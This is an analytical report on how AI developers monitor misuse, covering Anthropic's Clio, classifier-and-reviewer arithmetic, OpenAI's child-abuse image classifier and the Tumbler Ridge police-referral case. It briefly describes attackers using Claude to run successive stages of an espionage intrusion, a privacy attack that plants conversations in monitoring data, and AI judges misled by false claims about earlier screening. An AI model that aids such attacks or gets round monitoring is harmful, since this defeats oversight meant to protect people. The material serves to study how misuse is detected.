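2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
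4. A model gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 American elections and after launching the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, when it expected people to try things it had not foreseen. In the election runs, most of what Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. This was useful for enforcement, but Anthropic had already anticipated this kind of misuse.

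Clio's best-known accuracy figure comes from a test on 19,476 artificial conversations that Tamkin and colleagues generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting conversations by topic, but the test didn't measure how much misuse Clio finds. Clio might correctly put a fraudster's love letters under "creative writing", where nobody would examine them further.

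Clio can also check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' scores. The classifiers were wrongly flagging statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missing translations of sexually explicit text. Across groups, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71. But the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison would miss any mistake the model and the classifiers shared.

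Clio's privacy protections are weaker when analysts use it to find people who misuse models. For research, it discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes any summary that still includes private information. Anthropic skips both steps for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. It has little choice, since analysts need to identify an account to ban it.

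Even the research version may leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy to show that outsiders can sometimes expose another user's information by planting conversations in the data. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring further protections. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Anthropic still uses Clio, under the name Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions use it to run their own studies of how people use Claude. This lets outsiders study general usage, but not check the company's investigations.

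#### Following one user at a time

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single person doing something extremely dangerous. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a second Anthropic method that focuses on individual users. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then reads the summaries together and reports what the user seems to be doing. The report points to specific interactions, so a reviewer can check the model's conclusion.

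A request for Claude to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. It is much easier to tell which from a few hundred summaries in a row. The model also has instructions to report obvious harm that isn't on its list of things to look for, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives this way.

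Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Reviewers can therefore usually trust a summary, but these figures do not measure recall, the share of harmful users that the system finds.

The monitoring also helps show how well Anthropic had predicted misuse of its computer tool. Before launch, staff had worried about spam. Excluding known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues saw was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The staff were therefore right about the kind of misuse, and their safeguards may partly explain why the amount was limited.

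Analysts can also start with the users instead of the content. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. This kind of search can uncover new types of misuse by known groups, but not misuse by people analysts haven't thought to watch.

### What analysts cannot see

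A developer's analysts see only what passes through its own service. They can't investigate people who run open-weight models themselves, and they usually learn about misuse of a rival's chatbot only if the rival tells them. Some business customers also have agreements that Anthropic will not retain their conversations, and the platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement to hide its traffic.

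People can also use a hosted model to build a system that then runs without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished version runs on the government's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further programming help from Claude but left the system running.

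Companies also decide which cases to publish, and readers never learn about the ones they leave out. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It also competes with the Chinese labs it accuses of distillation, which gives it a stake in those accusations but doesn't make them false. Anthropic does publish some of its failures, including a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

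How far outsiders can check a published case depends on how much of the evidence they can see. For many of the hacking and influence cases, Anthropic published web domains, account names or server addresses that other investigators can look up. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation. An X user quoted by The National (2026) was therefore too sweeping in complaining, after the September report, that Anthropic says things that "cannot be verified". In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and most of the pathogens. It had good reasons, including the safety of scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but readers have to take its word for what happened.

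The same problem affects Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the espionage group whose software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack. Victims could confirm from their own systems that someone had broken in, but it is much harder for them to tell whether Claude or a person chose each step. The case was important because of Claude's role in those choices, and the best evidence of that role is in Anthropic's private records. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the group's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Google's discovery of a fully automated attack two months later makes this easier to believe, but does not verify the details of the 2025 case.

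Attribution is uncertain even for people who have the records. Anthropic had "low confidence" in its view that a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the agency itself, had used Claude to try to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. News coverage can easily omit such a qualification. Brandt wants AI companies to report on threats as routinely as social media companies do. Regular reports would let researchers compare cases over time and give other companies leads to follow, but the underlying records would stay private.

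Analysts' time is limited, though Anthropic's September report does not give the number of analysts the company employs or how long a case takes. Suppose a company has 20 analysts who each work 48 weeks a year, and each case takes one analyst three weeks. Together they can investigate 320 cases a year. If the company receives 5,000 plausible leads in that year, they cannot investigate about 94% of them, usually including misuse that looks minor at first.

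Analysts spend some of their time on repeat offenders. The man behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic builds detectors for an operation's habits so that analysts don't have to start each investigation from scratch. Anthropic reports that it also updated its classifiers using what it learned from the 832 accounts it banned for hacking. But an operator can change habits, and can learn which ones to change from the details that a company publishes to help other investigators.

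## Dividing the work between classifiers and reviewers

People can read only a tiny share of a popular model's traffic, so developers mostly use classifiers to select what reviewers see. Whether the reviewers' job is then manageable depends heavily on how rare the misuse is.

### Ten cases in a million

Suppose a million conversations include 10 cases of serious misuse. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 other conversations. About 0.9% of the flagged conversations are actual misuse, so reviewers have to read about 112 for each case they find.

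Better recall would barely raise precision, because nearly all the flags come from harmless conversations. A classifier that caught all 10 cases would still have a precision of only about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%.

The same classifier is much more precise when misuse is common. If 1% of the conversations were spam, it would catch 9,000 spam conversations and wrongly flag 990 others, so 90% of its flags would be correct. A developer might let software block spam at that precision, but nobody should ban a user over a flag for rarer misuse if 99% of those flags are wrong.

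Further checks fix much of the problem. Suppose a stronger, slower classifier rechecks the 1,009 flagged conversations, and reviewers then read the ones it also flags. Suppose also that each of these two checks catches 90% of the misuse that reaches it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations.

| After this step | Misuse remaining | Harmless conversations remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
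| No filter | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Fast classifier | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Strong classifier | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |
| Reviewers | 7.3 | 0.4 | 95% |

The strong classifier cuts the reviewers' reading from 1,009 conversations to 28. At five minutes each, that takes a little over two hours instead of 84. A company with 100 million conversations a day, whose reviewers each read for six hours a day, would need about 40 reviewers instead of 1,400. Anthropic saves computing power in the same way, by pairing a strong classifier with one that needs less computing power.

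However, each step misses some real misuse. By the end, the system has missed 2.7 of the 10 cases, although no step missed more than 10% of the real cases it checked. The developer can catch some of these by making the fast classifier more sensitive and having the strong one clear the extra false alarms.

The table is also a little optimistic. The harmless conversations that the fast classifier flags by mistake tend to be the ones that most resemble misuse, so the strong classifier would probably flag more than 2% of them too.

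### Why two layers can miss more than one

People often argue for layered safeguards by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if every layer checks every conversation and the layers' errors are independent. Independence means that misuse that gets past one layer is no more likely than other misuse to get past another. Under these conditions, two layers that each miss 10% of misuse will together miss 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

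Errors usually aren't independent, because some misuse is hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 80% of misuse is blatant, and each layer misses 1% of it. The other 20% is well disguised, and each layer misses 46% of that. Each layer then misses 10% overall, but together they miss 4.2%, more than four times the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent. Nearly all of the missed misuse is well disguised, the kind a careful criminal would produce.

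People and models may well struggle with the same cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this pattern in dilemmas about content moderation, or deciding which posts a website should remove. A reviewer's errors should overlap less with the classifier's if the reviewer has different evidence, such as payment records or the user's other accounts.

Telling one layer what the other decided also makes their errors less independent. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI judges that can inspect the evidence for themselves and found that a false claim about an earlier screening could still change their verdicts. Simply suppressing the influence of such claims can also remove helpful corrections. This matters for any developer that uses one model to check another's flags.

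The other condition, that both layers check everything, fails whenever reviewers read only what the classifier flags, because they can't catch the misuse it misses. If the classifier misses 10% of misuse and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the rest, the two together miss 10% + 9% = 19%, which is worse than either alone. But the reviewers also remove most of the false alarms.

In OpenAI's child safety work, human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse" (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, 2025). This keeps employees out of most people's private chats, but it also prevents reviewers from finding abuse that the classifier misses.

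Reviewers can reasonably look for missed spam by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this method is nearly useless for finding rare misuse. In the example, the fast classifier leaves one real case among 998,991 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Reviewers would probably do better by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, or by following leads from outside the classifier, such as tips from other companies.

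### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

Companies rarely publish figures on how a classifier changes reviewers' work. OpenAI published some in November 2026, when its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier.

Hash-matching misses images that nobody has catalogued, so the classifier estimates whether a new picture shows child sexual abuse. It also gives a separate signal for whether the picture may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives companies' reports of this material, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. A developer could hardly do this alone because, according to OpenAI's 2025 post, American law forbids red teaming AI models with such images, even simulated ones.

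The classifier is designed for people to check the images it flags. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST makes free software for both tasks and worked with OpenAI to connect it to the classifier.

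OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

These two figures are consistent. Suppose the existing tool flags 100 images, 10 of them abusive, and the new one flags 52, including the same 10. Precision rises from 10% to 19.2%, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.92. This factor is the same for any starting precision if both tools find the same abusive images, so the claim about precision adds no information to the claim about the number of flags.

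Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%. They don't give recall either, because both tools could be missing the same images.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results of their own, each measuring something different:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is the precision of the classifier's most confident flags, and the rest are presumably wrong more often.
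- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That share depends partly on the company's rules for banning people.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one kind of image.

The fal result is the most encouraging because it comes from reviewers checking flags on the company's own material, but another company might see very different precision. OpenAI's model card, a document describing how the classifier works and where it fails, explains that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. The invented classifier from the start of this section would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the items were misuse, compared with 0.9% when 10 in a million are.

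Unequal recall is the most serious weakness that the model card reveals. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore two and a half to four times that for the other groups. Reviewers can't correct this because they never see the missed images.

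Rodriguez and colleagues note that the gap would leave Black children less protected if the test set resembles real life. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since the makers of other child safety classifiers publish no model cards and nobody can tell whether their tools do better. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST and so has some stake in the launch, but the damaging figures come from OpenAI. ROOST also reports that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video.

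Google gives its classifiers the narrower job of tagging files that are probably AI-generated when it reports abuse images to NCMEC. It does this because investigators had said that working this out by hand could delay help for children in danger. In one 30-day period, the system tagged roughly 50,000 files, about 6% of those it analysed. The tag is meant as context, and investigators still decide whether a real child is involved. Leaving that decision to people is sensible, provided that busy investigators don't start treating the tag as conclusive.

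### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known test of whether a person with AI advice outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. It combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when deciding whether a conversation breaks the rules.

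Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment included both situations:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

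Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little idea which of the AI's answers to reject.

Those experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because few of them involved generative AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects could test that second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone.

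The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only weak evidence for dividing the work, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance.

Both analyses average over very different tasks, and neither settles how to review misuse. People could hardly check a million conversations without software, even if they would judge them better alone, so the findings matter more for the final decision on a flagged case. A developer that always lets reviewers overrule the software assumes that the reviewers are more accurate on such cases. The developer could test this by having reviewers and the software classify the same flagged conversations separately, with specialists settling the disagreements. The result may differ between subjects,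 since a reviewer who is good at spotting scams may be bad at assessing conversations about virology.

Most ways of dividing the work give a person the AI's advice, combine the two verdicts by some rule, or send each case to one or the other. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes the last as common in online content moderation. Software handles the obvious violations, and people get the ambiguous cases because they can use common sense and knowledge of the culture. But this only works if the software can identify the ambiguous cases. If it classifies a romance scam as harmless flirtation with high confidence, no reviewer will see the chat.

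A developer can rank cases and have reviewers start at the top instead of using a fixed threshold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated this with posts on Twitter. Software ranked each post by how hateful it looked and how much attention it had attracted in its first ten minutes. In every language, fully automatic removal either took down a lot of harmless posts or left up a substantial share of the hateful ones. About 1,000 moderators reading the highest-ranked posts could prevent most of the exposure to hateful posts in German. Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly because of the volume of posts and partly because the software was worse at detecting hate speech in that language.

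The simulation suggests that a company can't set one ratio of reviewers to users worldwide, because it needs more reviewers for languages in which detection is weak. The ranking would be harder to copy for a chatbot, because private chats have no audience and so lack the early popularity that gives a rough guide to the harm a tweet could do.

AI can also help with the writing that moderation involves. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to misleading posts. Participants wrote notes and revised them after feedback, and 1,354 other people rated the original and revised notes. The benefit depended on the type of feedback and how actively the writers engaged with it. A reviewer writing up a complicated case might similarly benefit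 from a model that argues the other side.

### Trusting the flag too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. Those studies involved older automated systems, but there is also evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

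Even reviewers who can see the whole conversation may overlook messages the classifier didn't flag. If it highlights three messages out of 200, a hurried reviewer may read only those three and miss an important one among the rest.

False alarms, by contrast, often lead people to stop using an automated aid, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper that mainly tests whether AI models defer too much to software that checks code for flaws. Reviewers would have good reason to ignore the fast classifier in the example, since a reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 of its flags without reading them would be right 99.1% of the time. A company that graded reviewers on accuracy would rate this reviewer highly. It would have to mix known cases of misuse into the queue to find out that the reviewer's recall was zero.

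Asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation makes them less likely to rely on it too much. In misuse review, the software could hide the classifier's score and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Reviewers would still know that each conversation had been flagged, unless the company also gave them some unflagged ones.

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. This favours explanations that point to particular messages, like the summaries Anthropic uses to monitor computer use, over a fluent paragraph about why the user seems dangerous.

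### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewers see some of the worst material people produce, and many in the wider moderation industry are contractors. Rodriguez and colleagues give protecting investigators' mental health as one reason to use child safety classifiers, since viewing a lot of traumatic material puts people at risk.

But a more precise classifier doesn't necessarily protect reviewers, because its effect on them depends on how managers use the time it saves. OpenAI's new classifier flags 48% fewer images and finds about as many abusive ones, so nearly all the images it removes from the queue are harmless. Reviewers have about half as much work but see about as much abuse as before. If the company then cuts the team in proportion, each remaining reviewer will see about 1.9 times as much abuse.

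Wrong flags can also do harm. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that they add to moderators' workload, distract them from real harm and may lead to burnout. It doesn't measure these effects, though the arithmetic makes them easy to believe. It also criticises how companies responded to reports of bad conditions. Once people saw moderators mainly as victims, there was pressure to automate their jobs, often instead of improving conditions or making better use of their knowledge.

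Software can also change what reviewers have to see. *HateBuffer* (2025) presents a tool that modifies hate speech before moderators see it, to protect their mental well-being. This seems most useful when moderators can decide a case from the general meaning. In a threat investigation, the exact words may be the evidence, so a reviewer would need a way to see the original. Hash-matching can spare reviewers from looking again at images that someone has already confirmed as abuse.

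### A trial that randomised patients

Medicine has much better evidence on how to divide this kind of work. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists advice.

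*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, with a false positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection just missed statistical significance, but a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, close to the 50% that using a single reader for every scan would have saved.

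The trial could also estimate how many cancers each system had missed, by counting those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, though this could have been chance. Recall, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group.

This is strong evidence that AI-supported screening can find more cancers with less work. It doesn't show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their scans read only by software.

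Misuse review also may not work as well as cancer screening. At least one radiologist looked at every scan, including those the AI rated low-risk, and so could catch cancers the AI missed. Cancer was also about 500 times as common as misuse in the million-conversation example. Roughly 28% of the women called back for further tests in the AI-supported group had cancer, a much higher precision than the fast classifier's.

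Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested an arrangement closer to independent layers. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the conventional procedure, though the study did not randomise patients.

No comparable randomised trial of AI misuse review seems to be public. OpenAI's evaluation of its image classifier compared two detection tools, not two ways of dividing the work between tools and people. A developer could run a trial by randomly assigning accounts to different review systems, such as one where reviewers see the classifier's score and one where they don't.

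This would be difficult for rare kinds of misuse. To distinguish a system with 90% recall from one with 80%, a trial would need about 200 real cases in each group. At 10 cases per million, that means 20 million conversations per group, and someone would still have to find the cases that both systems missed. A missed cancer usually comes to light when the woman later sees a doctor, but missed fraud may not, because the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Developers could start with spam, which is common enough that a trial would need far fewer conversations, and where a reviewer's mistakes do little damage.

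## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

When a reviewer confirms that a user broke the rules by writing about shooting people, the developer still has to decide whether the user is likely to shoot someone and whether to tell anyone. The conversation is much weaker evidence of what the user will do than of whether they broke a rule, because their actions also depend on things the reviewer can't see, such as whether there is a gun in the house.

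Developers therefore tend to require less evidence for a ban than for a report to the police. This makes sense because a wrongful report may lead to the user's arrest, which is more serious than a chatbot ban that the user can appeal. It is harder to say how much more evidence a report should require. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether it had enough evidence to report a user who went on to kill eight people eight months later.

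### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

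According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a ChatGPT user had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed her messages. Some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees saw signs of an imminent risk, while the company's leaders applied what a spokesperson called a "higher threshold".

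After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary writes that the company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. After the attack, OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her use of ChatGPT.

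In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, people who were at the school filed 30 more lawsuits, which add the claim that executives responsible for OpenAI's public image overruled its safety team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this claim, and no court has ruled on it.

| | OpenAI's statements | Press reports | Claims in the lawsuits |
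|---|---|---|---|
| What staff concluded | The company found no credible and imminent planning | Some employees saw an imminent risk and wanted to call the police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who decided | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs; the investigators report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer | Company leaders | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
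| Why | The case did not meet the threshold | Leaders applied a higher threshold than the employees did | Executives feared bad publicity |

The press reports and the lawsuits broadly agree that staff wanted to call the police, but they are not independent evidence. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), a later lawsuit by British Columbia relies on both the Journal's reporting and whistleblowers.

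### What went wrong at each step

Automated detection flagged the user's original account eight months before the attack, and people read what she had written. The problems began when they had to decide whether it met the threshold for calling the police.

OpenAI has worded that threshold in two ways. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* gives it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent planning, which is narrower, because someone can be dangerous without discussing their plans with a chatbot. A reviewer looking for plans would clear some users whom one looking for risk would report. This may partly explain why OpenAI's employees and managers reached opposite conclusions about the same messages.

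The word "imminent" was also a problem. If it means within days or weeks, OpenAI was right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. But imminence is a better test for sending officers immediately than for having somebody check on a troubled teenager.

The ban then left nobody watching her. OpenAI had closed the only account it knew about, and the police had never heard of it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, describes OpenAI's defence in court. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested that she get professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about its autumn 2025 updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. OpenAI had already closed her original account by then, so she must have been using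 her second one.

ChatGPT was therefore giving cautious answers on an account that OpenAI says it did not know was hers. It is unclear how many of the 1,800 refusals occurred on that account, but a system that counted refusals of violent requests on each account could have sent this one to a reviewer without anyone knowing whose it was. Her departure also shows a limit of refusing, since a company can no longer see the warning signs once a user moves to another company's model.

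### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter of 26 February lists several changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI has loosened its referral criteria because a user may be close to violence without having told ChatGPT the target, means and timing. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

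OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. It did not say in the letter when the looser criteria took effect. If they applied by the winter, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence, and it says hers would have met the new criteria. OpenAI does not mention such a recheck in the letter. Developers should probably recheck banned accounts whenever they loosen their criteria, since these accounts are few compared with all traffic and reviewers have already read their worst messages.

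OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they seem to need support.

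### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of users, how many cases concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or the totals for earlier quarters.

The figure does show that referrals are very rare. O'Leary's letter puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. With 500 million users, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American child protection nonprofit, in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. Those reports are mostly about material that already exists, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

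To judge the reporting threshold, outsiders would also need to know about the cases just below it. If reviewers considered 400 users and reported 200, outsiders would need to know whether any of the other 200 later hurt someone. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include figures on unreported users.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators may have been unable to tell whether he was making plans or role-playing, and OpenAI could easily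 fix this by sending both sides of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child or jailed an innocent man, and OpenAI includes it in its total number of referrals in either case.

### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a developer only has to decide whether the police would want to know about a user, not whether the user will attack anyone. The police often have other evidence, as they did here. The shooter had a history of mental health contacts with them. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), someone had also called them to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and had posted about guns on Reddit. This evidence is much more worrying alongside several days of messages about gun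 violence, though it doesn't prove that someone will kill.

It is less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew that she was unstable, and a warning in June would still have had to affect what happened the following February. Officers might have talked to her once and closed the file. Still, the chance of preventing eight deaths justifies many unnecessary police visits.

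Privacy is the most common objection to referring a user to the police. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell their families, and nearly all of them are harmless. But OpenAI's staff had already read this user's messages, so a referral would have required no more monitoring, though it would have disclosed information to the police, who may keep a record for years. How much that matters depends on the police. A referral threshold that works in Canada could be dangerous in a country that jails people for criticizing the government, which is one reason to want the list of countries that OpenAI left out.

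A lower threshold would also lead to more false accusations. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so most of the extra people referred would never have hurt anyone. Some would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can itself lead to harm.

The objection that more referrals would overload the police is weaker, at least for now. Ten times as many referrals would be about 8,000 a year. If each took six hours of police time, they would occupy about 28 full-time officers across many countries. The objection would become serious if developers started reporting everyone they banned for violence, because officers who receive mostly useless warnings will stop reading them carefully.

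A stronger objection to police reports is that they will stop people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot first, and the chatbot can suggest a doctor or a crisis line. If people learn that disclosing these thoughts can bring the police, those who want help may keep quiet, and someone planning an attack can still use the chatbot without mentioning the plan. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but the risk is a good reason to alert a parent or trusted contact before the police when there is time.

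OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police in June 2025 was probably too high. There are strong objections to reporting users automatically or reading many more private chats. Those objections are much weaker when staff have already read the messages, judged them bad enough for a ban, and disagreed about whether to call the police. In such cases, serious disagreement among trained reviewers is a reason to refer the user.

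### A novelist, a teenager and a planner

Suppose three people ask ChatGPT for a story in which a student attacks a school.

- The novelist has been working on the book for months, and mostly wants help with the survivors' dialogue.
- The teenager has just had a fight at school, gives the victim a real classmate's name and writes that it will happen on Monday. By Sunday the anger has passed.
- The planner names nobody and says it is all fiction, but keeps asking for changes that make the building in the story match a real one.

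A rule based on a stated target and date would pick out the teenager and miss the planner. Such a rule partly measures carelessness, and someone seriously planning an attack has more reason to be careful than someone who is merely furious. A looser rule that reported disturbing stories about schools would catch the planner, but also the novelist and many other writers.

Reviewers can do better by looking at behaviour over several weeks. The planner asks for details that the story doesn't need, and asks again after a refusal. This would justify a closer look, though it isn't conclusive, since a conscientious novelist may also want a realistic building. If the building turned out to be the user's own school, that would justify calling the police. The novelist needs no response. The teenager has named a person and a day, so somebody should act before Monday. A parent may be the best person to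 contact, but if OpenAI can't reach one in time, it should call the police.

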